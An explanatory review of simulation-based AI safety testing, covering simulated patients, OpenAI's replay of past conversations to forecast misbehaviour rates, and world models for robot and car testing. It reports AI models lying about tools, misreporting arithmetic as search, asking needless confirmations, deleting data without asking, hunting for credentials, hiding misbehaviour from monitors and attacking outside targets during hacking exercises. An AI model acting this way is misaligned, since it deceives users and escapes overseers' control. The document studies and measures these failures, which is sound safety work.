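The results were weaker on Twin-2K-500. Fan and colleagues tried thirteen ways of building the twins, and the correction improved all of them, but the highest correlation it reached was 0.299, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between people. The largest relative gain, 417%, was from 0.058 to that same 0.299.

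A related method corrects the overall distribution of answers and needs only the totals for earlier questions, not each person's answers. It gives some twins more weight than others and adds imaginary respondents, each of whom always chooses the same option. On a set of opinion surveys, the uncorrected twins put about 33% of answers under the wrong option, and the correction reduced this to 17%, which is still enough to reverse many survey results.

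Both methods work only for ratings and multiple-choice answers, so they can't correct what a simulated customer types to an agent. They also can't help when a twin's answers are unrelated to those of the person it represents. The assumption that relationships carry over from twins to people is hardest to check on a question that no real person has answered, which is where it matters most. The company would have to ask at least some customers about the new feature to find out whether the correction had worked. Fan and colleagues recommend continuing to base consequential decisions on human data.

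### Simulated patients

It would be wrong to run some tests on real people. A developer can't send suicidal people to an untested chatbot to see whether it makes them worse. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models to play patients, and several have asked clinicians to check parts of the test.

*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) describes simulated patients for testing AI systems that interview people before psychiatric treatment. Each patient has a fixed set of facts, so the testers know what a good interviewer should find out. In a pilot with psychiatric clinicians from Hopkins Medicine, an AI interviewer uncovered more of these facts than the clinicians did, but it rarely followed up on the safety concerns it detected. This finding is useful even if the simulated patients aren't very realistic, because failing to follow up on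 such concerns would be a mistake with a real patient too.

Claims about how a chatbot affects its users depend much more on how realistic the simulated users are. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier simulation in which language models played emotionally vulnerable users talking to popular character chatbots. In 34.4% of the conversations, the simulated users got worse on standard scales for depression and psychotic symptoms. This rate applies to real people only if the models deteriorate when a person would.

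*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that simulated patients do not change as people do. It compared simulated depressed patients with people in conversations about depression. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the people's messages were still stuck on the problem, with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn and soon became more positive. They also wrote too much and varied too little from one patient to another. The simulated patients were talking to a language-model counsellor, which may have sped up their change, but the findings were the same with a different counsellor model.

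A simulated patient who recovers after three messages will make almost any chatbot look therapeutic. Hoang and colleagues studied simulators built for training human counsellors, but developers who use similar simulators to test chatbots should expect the same problem. The simulator's design affected realism more than the language model's size did, so developers can't rely on a bigger model to fix the problem.

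Twenty mental health professionals compared the simulated patients, and their preferences closely matched the study's ranking. This is good support, but the ranking was based on human conversations from crowd workers and actors. The researchers did not have real clinical conversations for privacy and ethical reasons.

In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people with experience or knowledge of treating substance use disorders rated simulated patients for realism, and their average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale. The study also checked 26 characteristics of the simulated patients, such as age and the severity of their alcohol problem, and found strong agreement on most of them. However, a simulated patient can match its profile perfectly and still react to a chatbot in a way no real patient would.

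In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), psychologists and psychiatrists helped write and validate the criteria for judging chatbots' replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their work supports the scoring, but it would not make a simulated patient realistic. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of a suicide-risk test called VERA-MH, examines scoring and realism separately. It compares clinicians' safety ratings with one another and with a language model's, and it also assesses how realistic the simulated users are. Its conversations are synthetic too, so the check on realism relies on professional judgement rather than patients' data.

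For now, simulated patients are better at exposing harmful replies than at showing that a chatbot is safe. If a chatbot gives a simulated patient instructions for self-harm, a clinician can recognise the danger even though the patient isn't real. But the absence of such replies is evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulated patients say what real patients would, in a similar order and over a similar length of time. Companies that already run such chatbots could check this without putting anyone new at risk, by comparing their simulated patients with past conversations from users who have agreed to it.

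## Replaying past conversations with a new model

A company that already runs a chatbot has a large record of what real people typed to it. Before releasing a new model, the company can replay those conversations and have the new model write the next reply. The user messages are real but, unlike a simulated user's, they can't change in response to what the new model writes.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI replayed past conversations with a new model to estimate how often it would misbehave in ordinary use, and to find new kinds of misbehaviour before the public did.

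### From old conversations to a checked forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. Researchers randomly select user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and delete everything after each one. The remaining text, called a prefix, may include several earlier messages and GPT-5.2's replies to them. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in software that resembles the real product as closely as possible.

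An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and the researchers add any it finds to their list. For each kind on the list, they write instructions for a grader, a language model that labels replies. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that get its label. The researchers freeze the forecasts and instructions before the release, then run the same grader on real GPT-5.4 conversations afterwards and compare the results.

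This last step is unusual because most safety tests produce scores that nobody can compare with real-world results. A forecast of 25 hateful replies per 100,000, however, can be checked against the actual rate and found to be wrong.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging delusions, and nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations from business accounts or through other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file. The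 results may therefore miss some deliberate misuse, since someone planning to misuse ChatGPT may well prefer a temporary chat.

### How the forecasts did

The researchers compared their forecasts with those from a set of challenging prompts, real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses this set when deciding whether to launch a model, and it covers nine of the 20 kinds of harmful content. Across three changes of model, the real rates for those nine rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replaying conversations predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. For large changes across all 20 kinds, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

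The difference between 92% and 54% is less reliable than it looks. The challenging prompts gave six wrong predictions, and three of these were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the prompts seven times. Nine of the 13 cases also came from releases the researchers analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts made before anyone had seen the outcomes, replay was right in all four cases and the prompts in two.

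A fixed list of old prompts is also a weak substitute for an adaptive red team, and this one was not designed to estimate frequencies in ordinary use. The comparison provides some evidence that replay forecasts trends better than this list does, but none about how replay compares with people attacking the model.

The forecasts of exact rates were often close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast was 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a forecast of no change would correlate well with the real rates.

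That forecast of no change was the main rival in the GPT-5.4 study. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, and K is the number of replies with that misbehaviour among the N that the researchers checked. Lower scores are better. Replay scored lower than the forecast of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but on average it did not beat that forecast. These five kinds, with rates per 100,000 replies, include some of replay's best and worst results.

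| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed it. But replay also predicted that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts half as often as its predecessor, when in fact the rate rose. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

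Frequent kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average score. Replay would have come out ahead if the fabricated facts category were excluded, and OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report released with the model, that the grader for this category is known to be less precise. But dropping a category because its forecast failed would be unfair, and dropping the lies about tools would put replay much further behind.

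Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. Replay had a smaller error than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. A developer can't use this distinction before a release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change.

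The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. These did not significantly beat either the challenging prompts or the assumption of no change. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These significantly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006) but still not the assumption of no change. The researchers then found mistakes in the figures for both baselines. Correcting them weakened the result against the challenging prompts to p = 0.047, which the researchers say readers should not treat as confirmation. The April forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, but anyone deciding in early March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set.

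Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that is absent from the original conversations, because the new model writes its own replies. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and concluded that it would have found the problem in advance. This is encouraging, but the test was retrospective and covered only one, fairly common failure. The researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so they could not measure how often the audit misses such problems.

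### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations change after the release or because the test software differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until they had real GPT-5.4 conversations, then replayed them with GPT-5.4 in the test software. If the software matched the product perfectly, GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often in the replay as it had in the original conversations, so any difference beyond chance comes from the software. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from its own conversations with its replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's. Both sets of replies use the same model and software, so the difference comes from the conversations.

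The largest errors came mostly from the software. With a perfect test environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the programs that generated replies in the test and in the real product, which they say they have since fixed. Software errors can also partly cancel the other kind of error, so fixing only one kind may make a particular forecast worse.

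This experiment also roughly indicates how much it matters that a recorded user can't react. GPT-5.4's real conversations include its own earlier replies and people's responses to them, which the prefixes from GPT-5.2 lack. Switching between the two made only a modest difference, so people's reactions probably had little effect on most of these rates. Simulating several turns in early experiments did not meaningfully improve the forecasts either.

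Both results come from models that behave similarly. They are also less reassuring about harm that builds up slowly. If a new model would encourage a user's delusion a little more with each of thirty replies, a replay shows only one of those replies, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones.

Conversations also change while the model stays the same. The rate of many kinds of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI sometimes changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, but now think the most recent ones might be a better choice. OpenAI warned in the GPT-5.5 system card that its internal processing of the data also drifts over time.

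Before a release, a developer can measure the error that the test software introduces by replaying the old model on its own conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI found that the median error was a factor of 1.5. It then compared simulated GPT-5.6 with simulated GPT-5.5, rather than with real GPT-5.5 traffic, so that errors affecting both models would partly cancel. From this, it expected GPT-5.6 to misrepresent completed work about 30% less often.

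OpenAI never properly checked its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5. It had since changed the simulation so much that it judged a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. The European rules for simulated driving address this problem by requiring manufacturers to keep every version of the software behind their evidence. Without a similar rule, an AI developer can improve its simulator after each release and never find out how accurate its previous forecasts were.

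### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat requires little more than the text. A coding agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. Each result depends on the state of those systems at the time. The developer can't safely let an unreleased model repeat the task on live systems, because it might delete real data or leak a password.

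Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. When the agent asks to run a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. The researchers gave it four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command gets the original result, including any temporary fault;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands that need no outside connection;
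- a searchable collection of real tool responses from other tasks;
- access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. They gave a language model judge the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had no help, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

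A score of 50% means that this judge could not tell the difference, though a better one might. In OpenAI's later tests, with a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated endings won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer judge may be better at detecting simulations, or it may have detected differences between the agents, since the older models that did the original tasks have their own habits.

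Even convincing simulated tool responses are of little use if they make the agent misbehave more or less often than real ones would. To check this, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, and it misbehaved about as often as it had with real tools. However, the record of the original task helps most when the new agent does roughly what the old one did. If the new agent tries something nobody has tried before, the simulator has to invent more of the response, and dangerous new behaviour is likely to involve such untried actions.

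The method has produced at least one useful prediction about coding agents. Before using GPT-5.6 more widely inside the company, OpenAI predicted from replayed tasks that the model would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real internal use later showed an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a nearly finished GPT-5.6, so the prediction was not based only on tasks from an older model.

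OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison for the next model. On 54,218 replayed tasks, the grader flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

Replayed chats look much more like real use to a model than ordinary safety tests do. This matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or as tests. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For each type of traditional test, the figure was at least 98.9%, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

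Evidence from coding tasks is mixed on whether models recognise a replay as a test. In the replay for GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. Several models had done the original tasks, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models and not from the simulation. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading or monitoring in general was almost equally common in real and replayed tasks. When it excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness of being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This reduces the concern that such awareness explains Astra's better result, but a model can recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning.

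### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work, because only the developer has the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three newer models. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

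That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that replaying WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the rate in real use. An outside group could have discovered the problem without any of OpenAI's data if it could see when the model used its browser.

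WildChat is much less useful for agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. For six kinds of misbehaviour that often involve tools or longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. This seems inconsistent with the average error of 3.6 times that they give for a group of eight categories including these six, so they probably averaged the two figures differently. Larger errors for these six are still unsurprising, because short chats from 2023 are a poor guide to how an agent handles a long task.

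Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in forecasts of dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse, as one would expect when the doubts appear in the model's reasoning but not in its answer.

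They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, an automated tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. A less cautious reading is that ordinary chats might reveal how a model behaves when much is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that their grader, an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models. Another OpenAI model gave nearly the same ranking, but a grader from a different company would have been a better check.

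No outside group appears to have replicated the forecasts themselves. Anyone can replay WildChat with a new model, but checking the resulting rates requires the real ones, which for the GPT-5 models come only from OpenAI.

### Failures that a replay misses

Replaying a sample of old conversations will probably miss failures that are expected to occur only once in a much larger sample. OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day on a service with a hundred million daily conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting the estimate to account for this, but they have not yet done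 so.

Replaying old conversations cannot test situations they do not contain, however large the sample. If a new model can manage a bank account and the old one could not, nobody will have asked the old one to move their savings. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from a series of similar models, are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Replays also miss attacks adapted to the new model, because people wrote the recorded attacks for the old one and a replay stops after one reply, before an attacker could try again.

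The forecasts also depend on the grader. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide an error that affects both measurements. If the grader misses half of a model's lies both times, the forecast can match the observed rate of lying while both are half the true rate.

For coding agents, OpenAI tested its grader on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severe misbehaviour, and the grader flagged 97.6% of them on average over ten attempts. It did worse on unfamiliar problems. When the researchers removed the description of a problem from the grader's instructions, it rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down. At the time, staff mainly reviewed cases with the top two ratings, so they could easily have overlooked a new kind of severe misbehaviour even though the grader had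 detected it.

Graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to tell a lie from an honest mistake, but that reasoning is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. The drop from 73 severe flags to 34 may therefore partly reflect misbehaviour that is harder to see. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could catch many highly destructive actions without reading the reasoning, so concealment is less likely to explain any drop in flags for those actions.

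METR (2026), an independent group that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, raised this concern before Astra's release. It wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In its view, traditional testing before release can't establish whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Replaying more conversations wouldn't establish it either if the grader can't recognise the misbehaviour.

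OpenAI describes deployment simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other adversarial tests, which it says "remain necessary". Its report on Astra illustrates why. None of the 54,218 replayed coding tasks led to a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs whose instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so the real-world rate is uncertain. But employees' ordinary coding tasks would rarely have put it in that position.

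## Simulated roads and learned world models

A coding agent's simulated tools only have to return plausible text, but to test a car or a robot, a developer has to simulate what its cameras will see after each movement. That view depends on where objects are, how heavy they are and whether the robot's gripper is holding them. Developers build such simulators from equations, from recordings of a real place, or by training a model to generate video.

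### Equations, reconstructions and generated video

A physics-based simulator calculates motion from equations, as the braking simulator does on a small scale. Engineers build the scene from 3D models and set properties such as mass and friction, and the program computes what happens when objects touch. They can inspect and calibrate each parameter. But as Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Robotic Video World Models*, the equations rest on simplifying assumptions and model soft materials such as cloth poorly. Engineers also have to rebuild each real scene by hand, down to the lighting.

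Reconstruction avoids some of this work by using software to turn images recorded in a real street or kitchen into a 3D scene that a simulated camera can move through. The scene can look very much like the original, but images don't show how much a box weighs or what another driver would have done, so the developer still has to supply the physics and other people's behaviour.

A learned world model is a video generator trained on recordings of robots or cars and the actions they took. Given the latest frames and the next action, it generates the frames that should follow. It can start from a single set of camera images, so nobody has to build the scene. But it has no friction setting to check or correct, because whatever it has learned about friction is spread through the whole network. Mei and colleagues also report that objects in generated videos sometimes appear, vanish or change shape.

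A video generator can serve as a simulator only if it responds to actions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such models from those that only continue a video.

### The same drive, tested twice

Regulators already accept simulated drives as part of the evidence for approving a vehicle, so it matters whether test results depend on the choice of simulator. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial physics-based simulators. An automated search found dangerous scenarios in both, but running the same scenarios in each simulator produced notable differences in the safety violations and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. The researchers recommended using more than one simulator.

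*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2024) found that repeating a test in the same simulator often changed the result. A single simulated pass may therefore be partly due to chance, and so may some of the difference between two simulators' results.

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2024), in *Two Is Better Than One*, used such disagreements. They ran lane-keeping tests in two general-purpose simulators and predicted a failure only when both showed one. This predicted failures in a third simulator, a digital twin of a small physical car, better than either simulator did alone. Requiring agreement removes many false alarms, but it also discards any real failure that only one simulator can reproduce. Because the digital twin is also a simulation, the study doesn't show how well the method predicts failures on a road.

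Comparisons with physical vehicles are more informative and much rarer. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022), in *Mind the Gap!*, drove a small-scale car and its simulated counterpart with the same software, using corrupted and adversarial camera images. Many results carried over, but they also found serious gaps. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used a full-size car on a test track. Most tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and nearly all the safe ones stayed safe. This agreement is good enough for choosing which tests to run on a track, but it is weak evidence for skipping track tests, because the study covered only a handful of scenarios.

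Car companies have since begun to use learned world models. Waymo (2026) announced one in *The Waymo World Model* that generates camera and lidar (laser-scanner) data, including for events its cars would almost never meet, such as a tornado. There are hardly any real drives through tornadoes to compare such scenes with, so they are better for suggesting failures than for ruling them out. The most detailed published comparisons between world models and reality come from robot arms, which can repeat a task many times a day.

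### How a robot runs inside a generated video

The system under test is the robot's control policy, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test. It begins with the first images from a real session, taken by two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The policy takes these images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and returns a short series of commands for the joints and gripper. A separate program calculates where those commands would move the arm. The world model then generates the next frames, which go back to the policy, and the loop continues for 30 simulated seconds.

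Only the policy receives the task instruction. A world model given the instruction to put a cup in the sink might show the cup there regardless of what the robot did. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that text descriptions made world models follow the robot's actions less faithfully, so they gave theirs the same uninformative sentence for every robot task.

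A judge then scores the video. Jeon and colleagues used GPT-4o, which examined one frame per second and gave a score from 0 to 5. Pass-or-fail scoring would count it as a policy failure whenever the world model made the cup disappear, so their scale gives partial credit for progress up to that point. A video that breaks down at the moment of contact gets 3, while one in which the robot approaches the cup but never touches it gets 2. A policy's average score therefore depends partly on when the world model fails and is not a success rate.

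Each frame a video model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can grow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed several video models over 40 simulated seconds. In models that began with plausible clips, the viewpoint later drifted or one object turned into another. If a banana turns into something else before the gripper reaches it, the policy's next action is little evidence of what it would do with a real banana.

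### Ranking and level

Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real trials, and a simulator gives them 50%, 70% and 90%. The simulator ranks them correctly but overestimates each success rate by 30 percentage points. The error wouldn't affect a developer who only needs to choose the best policy, but a developer who releases any policy with a success rate of at least 50% would release all three, although only one reaches that rate in real trials.

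Researchers usually report three measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the real and simulated rates follow a straight line:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(ŝᵢ − ŝ̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(ŝᵢ − ŝ̄)²]

Here sᵢ is policy i's real success rate, ŝᵢ is its simulated rate, and the bars mark averages over the policies. The formula subtracts the average from each rate, so adding 30 points to every simulated rate does not change r. In the example, both sets of rates differ from their averages by −20, 0 and 20, so r is 1.

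Mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the researcher finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. The measure is the average of these differences over all the policies, so swapping two nearly equal policies adds little to it. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the simulated and real success rates, so it is the only one of the three measures that reflects the 30 points.

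Two more invented simulators show why a single measure is not enough.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Correlation | Rank violation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials | 20% | 40% | 60% | | | |
| Too generous | 50% | 70% | 90% | 1.00 | 0 | 30 points |
| Too flat | 38% | 40% | 42% | 1.00 | 0 | 12 points |
| Wrong order | 30% | 25% | 55% | 0.78 | 13.3 points | 10 points |

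The flat simulator also has a perfect correlation, but a developer who trusted it would think policy A was almost as good as policy C. The last simulator has the smallest average error, but it is the only one that would lead the developer to prefer A to B.

Mei and colleagues argue that simulated success rates are useful for ranking policies even when they don't match real-world rates. This is reasonable during development, when a team has to decide which of several versions to improve. But a safety decision usually depends on the actual success rate, because even the best available policy may fail too often.

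### Agreement with real robots

Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies in simulation and compared the results with the policies' scores on RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real robots. The 4,186 simulated trials took about 100 hours on a single high-end chip. The correlation with the leaderboard was 0.989 for partial-credit scores and 0.901 for plain success rates. With a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were 0.944 and 0.876.

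These are strong results for ranking policies, but they cover only eight. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.901. The correlation also doesn't measure how far the simulated success rates are from the real ones.

The researchers then edited the starting images so that the robot appeared to be in places such as a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility or an underwater station. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the original leaderboard. Jeon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could evaluate robots before they enter such places. But no robot had worked in the real places, so the comparison was with results from ordinary rooms. The correlation would be just as high if the world model changed the background but did not simulate any other effect of being underwater.

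Tu and colleagues provide better evidence on how closely simulated success rates match real ones. They compared real and simulated results for six policies from the same leaderboard, using 90 matched sessions per policy. The correlation was 0.983 and the mean absolute error was 2.4 percentage points, or about two sessions in 90. The rank violation was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, and came entirely from two policies that tied in simulation but differed by one success in the real sessions.

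However, their world model received the actions that each policy had produced in the matched session, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. This open-loop test shows that the model can predict the outcome of a known series of movements, but a developer with a new policy doesn't have those movements until the policy has run somewhere. If the policy runs inside the world model, a slightly wrong image may change its movements. The small error is also measured on totals, so a failure wrongly shown as a success can cancel out a success wrongly shown as a failure.

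Ma and colleagues studied what makes a world model a good evaluator. They collected 324,000 generated video segments from entries to a public competition. Each complete attempt at a task chained together 20 to 30 segments, for a total of about 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. People then graded whether each attempt ended the same way as the matching real one, and how realistic it looked.

Some common measures of video quality were misleading. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the human grades, because a frozen video has a perfectly stable background but doesn't reflect anything the robot does. Whether objects stayed recognisable was a much better indicator, with a correlation of 0.88. A developer who chooses a world model by how smooth its videos look could therefore choose a bad one.

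Ma and colleagues ran policies in closed loop on four tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket, and found that the competition models they compared often overestimated success. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real success rates. The paper's headline improvement of 14.9% is the gain over a general-purpose video model on an average of six video measures, not an improvement in the accuracy of success estimates.

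### Successes that never happened

The overestimates probably arise because most recordings of robots are demonstrations in which the robot succeeds. A world model trained on thousands of examples of grippers closing on objects that then rise may learn that objects rise when grippers close nearby. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a real robot that tried to lift a milk carton and failed. Given the same attempt, the world model generated a video of a successful lift, with no visible flaw to make a viewer doubt it.

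In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common such inventions are. They altered recorded movements, for example by slightly shifting where the gripper would end up, and asked people to look for impossible results, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. At first, 48% of their model's videos had a fault in how the robot and objects interacted. This fell to 6% after they trained it further with a second model that penalised such faults. Among four other world models, the figure ranged from 7.5% to 54%.

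They also checked whether the improvement led to better estimates of policies' success. The test used 240 series of movements from four policies, covering three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. The improved model's estimates had a mean absolute error of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model. The baseline overestimated success most for policies that rarely succeeded. Based on its fitted line, it would give a policy that always failed a success rate of nearly 9%, while its estimates for the best policies were roughly right. This is a problem for safety tests because the weakest policies are the ones they most need to reject.

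The comparison was with RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional simulator, so the 7.1 points measure the difference between two simulations. The gap from reality could be larger or smaller. Li and colleagues also trained their model partly on RoboTwin data, which probably made the agreement closer than it would be for an unfamiliar setting.

A world model can also predict a policy's success rate accurately while misrepresenting how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies failed in seven world models with how they failed in two conventional simulators and on a real humanoid robot. On RoboTwin, the world models had average errors of between 16 and 34 percentage points in how often failures came from a wrong plan, such as reaching for the basket instead of the cloth, or from clumsy execution, such as dropping the cloth. Even the model that best tracked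 success rates was poor at showing the stage at which each policy tended to fail. A team relying on it might work on the robot's planning when it needed to fix the robot's grip.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for conditions in which a small change, such as moving the basket a little further away, makes a policy start failing. On RoboTwin, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated how much the success rate changed. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, because developers need to know where reliable operation ends. The researchers tested these boundaries only against conventional simulators, so the size of the problem on real robots is still unknown.

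### Policies unlike those in the data

Good agreement on familiar policies may not extend to a new one. Jeon and colleagues trained their world model on recordings from the same type of robot set-up that the leaderboard uses, and all eight policies work on that set-up. If a new policy gripped objects by the edge or pushed them instead of lifting them, the world model would have to predict the results of movements that are rare in its data.

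Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models Dream of Success* why more recordings of the usual kind may not help. If a world model has seen only one action in each situation, it can learn what happened without learning what a different action would have caused. The glucose forecasters that could not separate the effects of insulin and food had a similar problem. On a set of simulated tasks, one world model rated about 80% of 484 failing attempts as likely successes, even after further training on the standard data.

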